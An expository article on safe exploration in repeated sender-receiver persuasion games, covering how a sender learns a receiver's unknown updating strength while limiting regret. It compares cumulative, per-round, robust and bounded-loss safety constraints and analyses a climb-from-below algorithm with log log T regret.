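# Safe exploration in sender-receiver games: learning an unknown parameter while protecting a baseline payoff

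## The repeated game: a sender, a receiver and one unknown number

Safe exploration means learning about an unknown environment by trial and error while keeping the losses from errors within bounds. The problem arises in sender-receiver games, where a sender sees the state of the world and chooses what to reveal about it. The receiver sees only what the sender reveals, then takes an action that affects them both. A sender who plays the same game many times may not know how strongly the receiver responds to evidence, and has to find out by sending messages and watching what the receiver does.

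*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an online marketplace that sends fraud warnings to its merchants. After a warning, the merchant either ships the order or asks for further verification. Some merchants treat a warning as strong evidence and others discount it. If the marketplace knew which kind of merchant it faced, it could adjust its warnings to suit. If it doesn't know, it can experiment, but when it issues warnings too freely, each one is weaker evidence of fraud and a sceptical merchant ignores them all.

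### Persuasion by a sender who commits

The rules for a single round come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both start with the belief, called the prior, that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants the just verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor reveals nothing, she always acquits. If the investigation settles every case beyond doubt, she convicts 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then leaves the judge with a belief of exactly 0.5, so she convicts in 60 percent of cases, even though she knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation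 to get convictions.

The prosecutor's investigation is a signaling scheme, which is a publicly announced rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. The posterior is the belief that Bayes' rule assigns after a signal. The model depends on commitment, meaning that the sender announces the rule in advance and cannot suppress or alter the resulting signal. A prosecutor who was free to report an incriminating result every time would do so, and the judge would ignore the reports. Kamenica and Gentzkow grant that commitment is a strong assumption, but they find real settings that come close to it. For example, US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers who want a major journal to consider a clinical trial must register it before enrolling anyone.

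The splitting lemma lets the sender choose a distribution of posteriors directly, which is easier than designing a scheme signal by signal. Under any scheme, the average of the posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, equals the prior. A scheme that raises the posterior in some cases must therefore lower it in others. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction. If the weighted average of a set of posteriors equals the prior, some signaling scheme produces exactly those posteriors with exactly those probabilities. Posteriors that satisfy this averaging condition are called Bayes-plausible. The prosecutor's posteriors are 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, and their weighted average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which equals the prior.

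There is an explicit recipe for the scheme. To produce posterior ν with overall probability p, the sender should send the corresponding signal in state ω with probability

ν(ω) × p / prior(ω).

If the defendant is innocent, the probability of the incriminating signal is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or three in seven. So a sender can choose the posteriors first and then calculate the signal probabilities that produce them.

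### A receiver who moves only part of the way

The judge in this story applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The receiver that Pan and colleagues study moves in the right direction after a signal but may not move far enough. Write μ₀ for the prior and ν for the posterior. The receiver acts on the belief

(1 − α) × μ₀ + α × ν,

where α, the updating strength, is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the receiver is an ordinary Bayesian. With α = 0 the receiver ignores every signal and acts on the prior forever.

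*Bias Detection via Signaling* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates α with an example about coins. A bag holds a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. Someone draws one of them, flips it and sees heads, which lowers the probability that it is the fair coin from 0.5 to about 0.36. A bet on the next flip of the same coin costs $1 and pays $1.40 on heads. A risk-neutral Bayesian now expects heads with probability 0.76 and takes the bet. Under the linear formula, a risk-neutral person who turns it down must have an α of 0.25 or less, so an observer can put an upper bound on α without asking about the person's beliefs.

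The formula is older than its use in persuasion. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) credit the idea to Ward Edwards's 1968 work on what they call conservative Bayesianism. Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2010), in *Non-Bayesian Learning*, use a more general version in which the weight on the prior can change from period to period and can even be negative. A negative weight corresponds to α above 1 and describes someone who overreacts to new observations. They find that people who underreact eventually forecast accurately, provided the weight they put on the prior does not depend on the newest observation, while people who overreact can become certain of something false.

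The reassuring half of that result does not apply to the repeated persuasion game. In the model of Epstein and colleagues, learners face one fixed truth and carry each new belief into the next period, so the effect of their underreaction disappears over time. In the game of Pan and colleagues, every round has a new state, and the receiver starts again from the same prior. A receiver with α = 0.70 therefore falls short by the same proportion in every round.

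De Clippel and Zhang introduced updating rules of this kind to persuasion, assuming that the sender knows which rule the receiver follows. Their results help explain why the linear rule is so convenient. The receiver's belief depends on the signal only through the Bayesian posterior, so the sender can plan in terms of posteriors and apply the distortion at the end. The sender also never needs more signals than the receiver has actions, because each signal can recommend an action. They also point out that a receiver who departs from Bayes' rule is not necessarily easier to manipulate, since at the extreme, one who never updates is the worst receiver a sender could face.

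Chen and colleagues, who cite experiments in which people's updating comes close to linear, studied a sender who does not know α. (They write the formula with a weight w on the prior, so their w is 1 − α.) Their sender tries only to establish, with as few signals as possible, whether the bias lies above or below some threshold, and it does not matter how badly the sender persuades the receiver while doing so. In Pan and colleagues' model, the sender has to learn α and earn its payoff from the same signals.

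### A small instance with numbers

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an instance that has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also labelled 0 and 1. In the marketplace story, state 1 could mean that the order is fraudulent and action 1 that the merchant asks for verification. State 1 has prior probability 0.25. The sender earns 1 if the receiver takes action 1 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the state.

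The receiver takes action 1 only if it believes state 1 has a probability of at least 0.60. Payoffs like those Chen and colleagues use would produce this cutoff. For example, the receiver might gain 2 from action 1 in state 1 and lose 3 from it in state 0, while action 0 gives 0 in either state. Action 1 then breaks even at a belief of 3/(2 + 3) = 0.60. The receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor, as is usual in this literature. The sender knows everything in this description except the true updating strength, which is 0.70.

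What posterior does the sender need to induce? The receiver takes action 1 if

(1 − α) × 0.25 + α × ν ≥ 0.60, that is, if ν ≥ 0.25 + 0.35/α.

The receiver's belief must rise by 0.35, from the prior of 0.25 to the cutoff of 0.60. Because the belief moves only a fraction α of the way from the prior to the posterior, the posterior must be 0.35/α above the prior. For α = 0.70, that is an increase of 0.50, to a posterior of 0.75.

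The averaging condition implies that the sender can earn at most 1/3 per round. Suppose the posterior is at least 0.75 with probability p. These posteriors contribute at least 0.75 × p to the average, which must equal 0.25, so p is at most 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The sender reaches this bound with a scheme that produces a posterior of 0.75 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. By the recipe above, the sender always sends the high signal in state 1 and sends it with probability 1/9 in state 0.

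Silence earns the sender 0, since the receiver acts on the prior of 0.25. Full disclosure, which always reveals the state, earns 0.25, because the state is 1 a quarter of the time and the receiver then acts on a belief of 0.775, well above the cutoff. Full disclosure can also serve as the sender's fallback. A sender who wrongly took the receiver for a Bayesian would aim for a posterior of 0.60 and expect to earn 0.417 per round. But the receiver would act on a belief of 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.495 and never take action 1, so the sender would earn 0.

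The best scheme changes with α as follows.

| Updating strength α | Posterior needed | Chance of the high signal in state 0 | Best payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.467 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.018 | 0.263 |
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.067 | 0.300 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.152 | 0.364 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.222 | 0.417 |

The table starts at α = 0.467 because no posterior can exceed 1. The condition 0.25 + 0.35/α ≤ 1 requires α to be at least 0.35/0.75, or about 0.467, and persuasion is impossible below that level. For example, a receiver with α = 0.40 who learns for certain that the state is 1 still acts on a belief of only 0.55. At the threshold, the best scheme is full disclosure, and as α rises above it, the sender can mix in more false alarms.

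### Many rounds, and what the sender sees

The game lasts T rounds, and α is the same in every round. In each round the sender announces a signaling scheme, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Chance then draws a new state from the prior, and the sender observes it. The scheme generates a signal, the receiver takes the action that looks best in that round, and the sender sees the action.

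That action is the sender's only evidence about α, and it shows only whether α reaches a threshold. If the receiver takes action 1 at a posterior of 0.75, α is at least 0.70; otherwise, α is below 0.70. More generally, action 1 at a posterior ν above the prior means that α is at least 0.35/(ν − 0.25). The sender learns nothing from the low signal, because every possible receiver takes action 0 at a posterior of 0. A signal is informative if the receiver's action after it depends on α. Under the best scheme for α = 0.70, an informative signal occurs in one round out of three on average.

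### Regret and how fast it grows

The usual yardstick for a learner in this position is regret, the total payoff lost over T rounds against a player who knew the unknown parameter from the start:

regret = T × (best payoff per round for the true α) − (the learner's expected total payoff).

In the small instance, regret is T/3 minus the learner's expected total payoff. A sender who never experiments and fully discloses the state in every round loses 1/12 per round, or about 833 over 10,000 rounds and about 83,333 over a million. If α is below 0.467, regret is zero however the sender plays, because knowing α would not have helped. Regret sums losses over the whole game, so a learner can have very low regret and still earn nothing in some rounds.

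Researchers can rarely calculate regret exactly, so they bound its growth. Li and Lin (2025), in *Information Design with Unknown Prior*, explain the two notations used for these bounds. An algorithm has regret O(f(T)) if its regret is at most a constant times f(T), where the constant may depend on the details of the game but not on T. A lower bound of Ω(g(T)) means that for every algorithm the sender could use, there is some case in which its regret is at least a constant times g(T). If the two bounds grow at the same rate, no algorithm can improve on that rate, though a better constant may still be possible. An algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T is called a no-regret algorithm, and its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

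Four rates of growth matter here. The logarithms below are to base 2, and another base would change only the constants.

| | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| √T | 100 | 1,000 |
| log T | 13.3 | 19.9 |
| log log T | 3.7 | 4.3 |

A sender's regret grows linearly if it settles permanently for a second-best scheme. Regret of order √T is typical of learning from averages. In Li and Lin's model, the sender doesn't know the prior instead of α, and they note that estimating the prior from the observed frequencies of the states causes regret of at least order √T because of sampling error. Log T and log log T both grow so slowly that the constant can matter more than the rate at realistic horizons. With base-2 logarithms, an algorithm with regret 2 × log T would still have lower regret after a million rounds than one with regret 10 × log log T.

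### Bandit problems

The multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is the standard simple model of learning while collecting rewards. In each round, a learner pulls one of several arms and receives a random reward from that arm's distribution, whose average the learner does not know. The learner never sees what rewards the other arms would have given. An arm that has produced a reward once in five pulls may be worse than one that has produced a reward three times in five, or it may have been unlucky, and the learner needs more pulls to find out. Regret has the same meaning as before, with the arm of highest average reward as the benchmark. If each reward is either 0 or 1, the best achievable regret in the worst case grows like √T.

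A signaling scheme is an arm in this sense, and announcing it for a round is a pull. Having infinitely many arms would normally make learning harder, but these all depend on the same α, so the sender can learn about many schemes from a single response. For example, a receiver who takes action 1 at a posterior of 0.75 would also have taken it at 0.80 or 0.95. The response is also noiseless, because the posterior determines the action even though the signal is drawn at random. One informative signal therefore settles a comparison that could take a bandit learner hundreds of pulls.

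## Four meanings of "safe" exploration

Methods of safe exploration differ in which losses they limit and when. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven common ways to write a safety constraint in that field alone, and found little earlier work on how they relate.

Four safety guarantees matter for a sender with a known default policy. A cumulative constraint sets a minimum for the total payoff so far, and a per-round constraint sets one for the payoff of each round. Robustness to all candidates requires every choice to be acceptable under every parameter value not yet ruled out. Bounded loss allows failures but limits how many occur and how much payoff they lose.

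Write b for the baseline payoff per round and κ for the slack, the fraction of the baseline that the learner may give up. With b = 1 and κ = 0.1, the floor is 0.9 per round. Three payoff sequences then come out differently:

| Payoffs | Total above the floor at all times | Total above the floor at the end | Every round above the floor | Loss against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds of 1.2, then 0 | Yes | Yes | No | 1, in one round |
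| 0, then 1.3 forever | No | Yes, from round 4 on | No | 1, in one round |
| 0.95 forever | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.05 per round, without end |

### A floor under the running total

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduce the cumulative constraint with a fictional company that wants to test new content for its website. The company needs cash for its operations, so at no point can it afford to have lost more than 10 percent of its usual revenue. If xₜ is the expected payoff of the learner's choice in round t, the constraint is

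x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ ≥ (1 − κ) × b × t for every t from 1 to T.

The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget. Each round of the baseline adds κ × b to the budget, or 0.1 in the example, and each round with zero payoff subtracts 0.9. A learner with a budget of zero must therefore play the baseline nine times before trying something that might have zero payoff.

Ten rounds of 1.2 give the learner a budget of 12 − 9 = 3. The learner can then earn 0 in rounds 11, 12 and 13 without breaking the constraint, but a fourth zero would leave a total of 12 against a floor of 12.6. A learner who earns 0 in the first round has no budget yet and breaks the constraint at once, and the payoffs of 1.3 that follow don't undo the breach.

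They do help if only the final total matters. After three rounds the learner with the early zero has 2.6 against a floor of 2.7, and after four rounds it has 3.9 against 3.6. This final-round version suits an investor who looks only at the closing balance, but not the company that needs cash every day. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, an algorithm designed for the final-round version achieved low regret by exploring early, but fell below the floor in the early rounds.

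*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) studies a compromise in which a manager checks the total only at fixed intervals. The early zero would pass if the manager checked every four rounds. But if the checks can come at any time, the learner has to be ready for one in every round, which is the original constraint again.

### Expected payoffs, actual payoffs and uncertain baselines

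The learner's choices depend on what it has seen, which is partly random, so the total in the formula is random too. The weakest constraint requires the inequality to hold only on average over all the ways the game could go. Suppose a learner earns either 0 in every round or 2 in every round, with equal probability. Its average payoff is 1, which meets the constraint in expectation, even though half the time it earns nothing.

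A high-probability constraint rules this out by requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total stays above the floor in every round. Wu and colleagues show how to use this constraint to satisfy the one in expectation when payoffs cannot be negative. The learner sets δ = 1/T and uses a slightly smaller slack, (κ − δ)/(1 − δ), so that the runs that stay above the floor make up for the rare ones that don't. For κ = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, the smaller slack is about 0.099.

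Both versions concern expected payoffs. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) instead constrains the payoffs that the learner actually receives, and requires the floor to hold on every sample path, meaning in every possible run. The paper is motivated by borrowers such as a start-up that must earn enough to service its debt. Its algorithm tries an unfamiliar option only if the total payoff would stay above the floor even if that option paid nothing. This requires the default to pay a known constant amount, or at least an amount within a known positive range.

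A sender's default payoff may not be that steady. In the small instance, full disclosure pays 1 when the state is 1 and 0 otherwise. Three times out of four, the sender earns nothing in the first round and falls below any positive floor. Even a sender who never experiments would usually violate the sample-path constraint.

For the sender, a floor on expected payoffs makes more sense than one on actual payoffs. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) reject comparing actual payoffs with those the default would actually have produced for their setting, because even the best policy can have bad luck. An allowance for luck would have to grow like √t, which makes the constraint looser over time.

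The floor also depends on how well the learner knows the baseline. The sender can calculate the average payoff of full disclosure from the prior alone, as long as persuasion is possible. A company may have years of records on its current strategy, and *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) first assumes that the company knows that strategy's expected reward, then drops the assumption. Without that knowledge, a learner can protect itself by using a low estimate for the new option and a high one for the baseline.

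Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, points out that comparing a low estimate of an option's payoff with a high estimate of the floor can make even the baseline look unsafe. Suppose the floor is 90 percent of the baseline's payoff, so the baseline always exceeds it by a tenth of that payoff. If the learner knows only that the baseline pays between 0.8 and 1.2, the low estimate of its payoff is 0.8 and the high estimate of the floor is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the baseline appears to fall 0.28 short. Cheng instead estimates the difference between an option's payoff and the floor directly, so that errors common to both cancel out. In one set of simulations with varied past data, this reduced the share of rounds in which the learner fell back on the baseline from 88 to 19 percent. Re-evaluating past choices with newer data reduced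 it to 0.5 percent.

### A floor in every round

Under a per-round constraint, good rounds can't pay for bad ones:

xₜ ≥ (1 − κ) × b for every t.

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) motivates the per-round constraint with clinical trials, where each round is a different patient. Ten patients who do better than usual don't justify giving the eleventh a treatment that the doctors expect to fail. The sequence of ten 1.2s and a zero satisfies the cumulative constraint but violates the per-round one. Any sequence that satisfies the per-round constraint also satisfies the cumulative one, because adding up the per-round inequalities gives the cumulative inequality.

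If each round had an independent 1 percent risk of falling below the floor, the chance of at least one breach in 100 rounds would be about 63 percent. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) therefore defines safety over all time steps jointly, and distinguishes this from the weaker guarantee that each step is probably safe. Khezeli and Bitar obtain the joint guarantee from per-round guarantees by keeping the sum of the per-round risks at or below δ. For example, a learner could keep the overall risk over 100 rounds to 5 percent by allowing 0.05 percent in each.

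Khezeli and Bitar also need a floor strictly below the baseline. At first, their learner knows only that the baseline is safe, and it learns by mixing in a small amount of something else. If κ were 0, even a slight loss from the mixture would violate the floor. A positive κ allows some loss in every round, but the learner cannot carry unused allowance forward for a riskier experiment later.

Even this constraint doesn't protect every individual, because it applies to the expected reward of a treatment, and a patient can respond badly to a treatment that is good on average. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) makes a stronger claim, that the constraint keeps experimentation from harming any single patient.

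### Choices that work for every candidate

How can a learner obey a floor without knowing what its choices will pay? The usual answer is to keep a set of parameter values that fit the evidence so far and to make only choices that would be acceptable for all of them. If Cₜ is the set in round t, a robust choice c satisfies

expected payoff of c under θ ≥ (1 − κ) × b for every θ in Cₜ.

Moradipari and colleagues build their set of safe actions this way, so they satisfy the per-round constraint as long as Cₜ contains the true parameter. Because their observations are noisy, Cₜ contains it only with high probability. If no action passes the test, the learner plays a mixture of the baseline and a little random exploration.

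Pan and colleagues use the same idea with a different standard of acceptability. They call a scheme interval-safe if the receiver would follow its recommendations for every α in the current interval. Suppose the sender knows that α lies between 0.60 and 0.80. The scheme designed for 0.60 is interval-safe because a receiver who updates more strongly will follow it too, and it earns 0.30 per round. The scheme designed for 0.70 would earn 0.333 if α were 0.70 or more, but nothing if α were 0.65.

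A sender who chose the second scheme and happened to face a receiver with α = 0.70 would satisfy the per-round constraint in that round. The choice would still not be robust, because the sender could not have known that it would work. Robustness depends on what the learner knew when it chose, so no payoff sequence can show whether a learner was robust.

Robustness can also be too restrictive. Pan and colleagues give an example with three states and three actions in which no posterior induces a particular action for every candidate α in a wide interval. A sender who insisted on robustness from the start would give up that action, even if it were valuable at the true α.

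### A few failures at limited cost

Under bounded loss, a learner may make at most N failed choices and lose at most C on each, so its total loss from failures is at most N × C. These limits can grow slowly with the length of the game. Both sequences that contain a zero meet the guarantee with N = 1 and C = 1. The guarantee ignores whether the zero comes first or last, although the timing would matter greatly to a company short of cash.

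Conversely, a steady payoff of 0.95 never falls below the floor of 0.9, but it loses 0.05 per round against the baseline, or 500 over 10,000 rounds. A learner can therefore obey both constraints while its total loss grows without limit.

Some guarantees combine a floor with bounded loss. In Cheng's version of the cumulative constraint, the learner can start with a reserve, and a reserve of 0.9 would be just enough to cover a payoff of zero in the first round. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) replaces the fraction κ with a requirement that the expected total loss against the baseline grow at most logarithmically with time.

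### The dispute over the word "safe"

Pan and colleagues call their algorithm for two states and two actions "Safe Exploration". It uses interval-safe schemes and has bounded loss, but it satisfies neither the cumulative nor the per-round constraint.

The small instance, with a true α of 0.70, shows this. The algorithm starts from 0.467, the lowest α at which persuasion is possible, and its first step is 0.5. Its first probe is therefore the scheme for α = 0.967, which produces a high posterior of only 0.61, while this receiver needs 0.75. The sender's expected payoff in round 1 is 0, compared with 0.25 from full disclosure, which immediately violates both constraints for any slack smaller than the baseline. The sender repeats the probe until the high signal arrives, which takes 2.4 rounds on average, and earns nothing in the meantime.

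There is still a reasonable case for the name. The algorithm approaches the true α from below in small steps, and most of its probes in a long game induce the wanted action. It makes at most one failed probe per phase, so at most five in a game of 10,000 rounds and six in a game of a million. Each failed probe adds at most 1 to expected regret. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) traces the danger of exploration to actions whose consequences the learner does not understand well. Here the sender understands them completely, and the worst result of a failed probe is that the receiver takes the default action for a few rounds. Because regret grows so slowly, the sender's expected total also ends up above the baseline's floor in a long enough game.

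One argument against it is that the first failure can come in the first round, before the sender has earned anything, and the algorithm doesn't make the sender build up a budget first. Another is that bounded loss is a matter of degree. The binary search that Pan and colleagues use for comparison makes at most 27 failed probes in 10,000 rounds, again losing at most 1 on each, and they don't call it safe. The version of their algorithm for many states and actions begins with a stage that narrows the range of α "without caring about utility loss".

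The word "safe" fairly describes the side from which the algorithm searches, but it is misleading about what the algorithm guarantees. Readers who know the work of Khezeli and Bitar would expect a minimum payoff in every round, which this algorithm does not guarantee. A marketplace that had promised its investors a minimum return at all times could not rely on it to keep that promise.

### Dangerous states

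A fifth use of "safe" concerns the states a learner can enter more than the payoffs it collects. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) deals with systems that could break while they explore. Several of the constraints that Wachi and colleagues describe keep a learner out of unsafe states, for example by limiting the probability of ever entering one.

A payoff constraint can't replace such a rule. Suppose the zero after ten rounds of 1.2 came from a robot that drove off a ledge. The cumulative constraint would have permitted the move, since the budget covered one zero. But the broken robot would keep earning zero, and by round 14 the total would be below the floor, with no working baseline to return to. A per-round constraint can fail too. Garcelon and colleagues note in their reinforcement learning paper that an action can be safe in a single step and still lead to a state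 from which the learner cannot recover.

Regret-like measures can leave out the damage from exploration entirely. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines a standard that compares a learner's prospects with the best still available from its current position. By that standard, an agent stuck in a trap is acting optimally, because nothing it could do would help.

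The repeated persuasion game has no such traps. Each round starts afresh, so full disclosure earns as much after a failed probe as before it.

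## Why cautious probes beat binary search

Pan and colleagues show that finding α by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values, leads to large losses because a guess that is too high loses far more than one that is too low. Their Safe Exploration algorithm therefore approaches α mostly from below.

### What a probe costs

The posterior ν(m) is just high enough to persuade a receiver with updating strength m. In the small instance, ν(m) = 0.25 + 0.35/m, so the true α of 0.70 requires a posterior of ν* = 0.75. To probe m, the sender plays the best scheme for m until the high signal arrives. The receiver's action then shows whether α is at least m.

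Probes of 0.60 and 0.80 are both off by 0.10, but the sender loses ten times as much per round with the higher one. At 0.60, the high signal arrives less often than it could, and the sender earns 0.300 per round instead of 0.333, a loss of 0.033. At 0.80, the receiver never takes action 1, and the sender loses the whole 0.333.

The cost of a whole probe also depends on how long it lasts. In each round the high signal has probability 0.25/ν(m), so it takes ν(m)/0.25 rounds to arrive on average. A sender who knew α would earn 0.25/ν* in each of those rounds, which comes to ν(m)/ν* over the probe. The probing sender earns nothing until the high signal arrives, then earns 1 if the probe is safe and 0 if it fails. The expected regret from a probe is therefore

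(ν(m) − ν*)/ν* if m ≤ α, and ν(m)/ν* if m > α.

| Value probed | Posterior after the high signal | Average length in rounds | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.833 | 3.33 | 0.111 |
| 0.69 | 0.757 | 3.03 | 0.010 |
| 0.70 | 0.750 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 0.743 | 2.97 | 0.991 |
| 0.80 | 0.688 | 2.75 | 0.917 |
| 1.00 | 0.600 | 2.40 | 0.800 |

The loss from a failed probe is at most 1, because ν(m) is then below ν*. The loss is largest when a scheme narrowly fails, because a bolder scheme sends the high signal more often, so the sender finds out sooner that it doesn't work.

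### Where binary search loses

Binary search starts with the interval from 0.467 to 1, probes the midpoint, keeps the half that must contain α, and repeats. The sender then settles on the best scheme for the lower end of the final interval, and this scheme is interval-safe.

If the lower end is a distance g below α, the sender loses an amount roughly proportional to g in every remaining round. To keep the total loss from growing with T, the sender needs g to be about 1/T, which takes about log T halvings. The version of binary search that Pan and colleagues analyse makes 2 × log₂ T probes, rounded up, or 27 for 10,000 rounds.

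In binary search, the safe probes lose little payoff. Each midpoint is at most half an interval away from α, so the maximum loss from a safe probe halves along with the interval. In the small instance, all the safe probes together lose at most 1.14. The loss from a failed probe doesn't shrink, because even a near miss loses the whole payoff. If α is equally likely to be anywhere in the starting interval, each midpoint has an even chance of being too high. About half the probes then fail, losing nearly 1 each, and regret grows in proportion to log T.

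Binary search does much better when a small error in either direction causes only a small loss. In *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes*, Paes Leme and Schneider (2018) consider a learner who guesses a hidden number and loses the distance between the guess and the truth. With binary search, each loss is at most the length of the current interval, and the total loss stays below a constant however long the game lasts.

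Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets*, find the same in a market with one seller and one buyer. A platform posts a price to both, and any price between the seller's cost and the buyer's value produces all possible gains from trade. If the gap between cost and value is narrow, the platform may need many attempts to find such a price, but each failed attempt loses little because there was little to gain. Searching by repeated halving has total regret of at most 1.

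### Climbing from below

Safe Exploration works as follows.

1. Start with the interval from the lowest α at which persuasion is possible to 1, and with a step ε of 1/2.
2. Probe the lower end plus ε, then the lower end plus 2ε, and so on upwards.
3. At the first failed probe, stop. The value that failed becomes the new upper end, and the last value that worked becomes the new lower end. If nothing worked, the lower end stays where it was.
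4. If the next value would lie above the upper end and no probe has failed, keep the part of the interval between the last value that worked and the upper end.
5. Square ε and return to step 2.
6. Once the interval is no longer than 1/T, play the best scheme for its lower end in all remaining rounds.

One pass through steps 2 to 5 is a phase. The first failure ends it, which is why no phase has more than one.

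If a phase starts with an interval of length L, a step ε of about L² keeps the total loss from safe probes below a constant that doesn't depend on L. The sender makes at most L/ε safe probes, and each loses at most a constant multiple of L, so together they lose at most a constant multiple of L²/ε. With a step of L³, this total could grow like 1/L as the interval shrinks, and safe probes would become the main source of loss. With a step of L/2, the interval would only halve in each phase, so the sender would need about log T phases and could have a failure in each.

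Powers between 1 and 2 also work. Feng and colleagues' algorithm for markets with many sellers and buyers uses a step of about half the 3/2 power of the interval's length. Squaring the length narrows the interval faster, so it needs fewer phases.

### Ten thousand rounds, probe by probe

With a true α of 0.70 and T = 10,000, the algorithm goes through five phases.

| Phase | Step | Safe probes | Failed probe | Regret from safe probes | Regret from failed probe |
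|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | none | 0.967 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1/4 | none | 0.717 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 0.529, 0.592, 0.654 | 0.717 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 11, from 0.658 to 0.697 | 0.701 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1/65,536 | 187, from 0.69715 to 0.69999 | 0.700004 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

After phase 5 the interval is 1/65,536 long, which is shorter than 1/10,000, so the sender settles on the scheme for 0.69999. By then it has made 206 probes over an average of about 620 rounds. That scheme loses about 0.03 over the rest of the game. Total expected regret is about 5.7, compared with about 833 for full disclosure in every round.

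The five failures account for 4.8 of the 5.7. The sender learns nothing from one of them, the probe of 0.717 in phase 3, because that value already failed in phase 2. Phase 3 starts with an interval exactly 1/4 long, so the fourth step of 1/16 reaches its upper end, which the algorithm probes if the scan gets that far. Skipping this probe would reduce the total by 0.98 and leave the sender with the same interval.

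The failures in phases 1 and 2 come from the large opening steps. If the sender started with a step of 1/16, it would skip both phases and have a total regret of 3.9. But a small opening step is worse against a receiver who updates strongly. With α = 1, the sender would make eight safe probes in the first phase, most of them far too cautious, and its total regret would be about 2.0 instead of 0.2. The size of the first step affects the constant in the regret bound but not the rate of growth.

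### Why regret grows like log log T

The upper bound follows from two facts: each phase costs at most a constant, and there are about log log T phases.

For the cost of a phase, start with the safe probes. Between 0.467 and 1, the posterior ν(m) falls by at most 1.61 per unit of m. A safe probe at a distance d below α therefore costs at most 1.61 × d/0.75, or 2.14 × d. The last safe probe in a phase is less than ε below α, because the next step up would have passed α. The one before it is less than 2ε below, the one before that less than 3ε, and so on. Since there are at most L/ε safe probes, their distances add up to at most

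ε × (1 + 2 + … + L/ε) = L²/(2ε) + L/2.

From phase 2 onwards, L is at most the previous step and ε is the square of that step, so ε is at least L². The first term is then at most 1/2, and so is the second, because L is below 1. In phase 1, the interval is 0.533 long and the step is 0.5, so the sum is about 0.55. The loss from safe probes in any phase is therefore at most 2.14, and the single failure adds at most 1, so the total is at most 3.14.

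The number of phases depends on how fast the step shrinks. At the end of a phase, the interval is no longer than the step just used. The steps are 2⁻¹, 2⁻², 2⁻⁴, 2⁻⁸, 2⁻¹⁶, with the exponent doubling each time. The search can stop once the exponent reaches log₂ T, which takes log₂ log₂ T doublings, rounded up. Adding the first phase gives five phases for 10,000 rounds and six for a million. The sender needs a seventh only when T exceeds 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

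When the search ends, the lower end of the interval is within 1/T of α, so the sender loses at most 2.14/T in each remaining round, or 2.14 in total. For T = 10,000, regret is therefore at most 5 × 3.14 + 2.14, or about 17.9. The actual regret of 5.7 is much lower, mainly because the bound is calculated as if ν(m) were as steep at every safe probe as it is at the bottom of the range.

### The seller's version of the problem

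This search comes from Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton's *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003), which concerns a seller who posts a price to each buyer in turn. The IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* page credits the paper with founding the study of learning from posted prices and describes its three settings. In the simplest, every buyer values the item at the same amount, which the seller doesn't know.

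A seller who sets a price below the buyers' common value loses the difference, and one who sets it above that value loses the sale. If the value is $0.70, asking $0.69 loses the seller one cent, while asking $0.71 loses 70 cents. The price corresponds to the value m that the sender probes, and the buyers' value corresponds to α.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina describe the original algorithm in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014). It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and a step of 1/2, and raises the price one step at a time until a buyer refuses, which starts a new phase. Kleinberg and Leighton proved that the seller's regret grows like log log T and that no algorithm can achieve a slower rate. Paes Leme and Schneider note that binary search followed by a fixed price guarantees only O(log T), and call the improvement over it "surprising".

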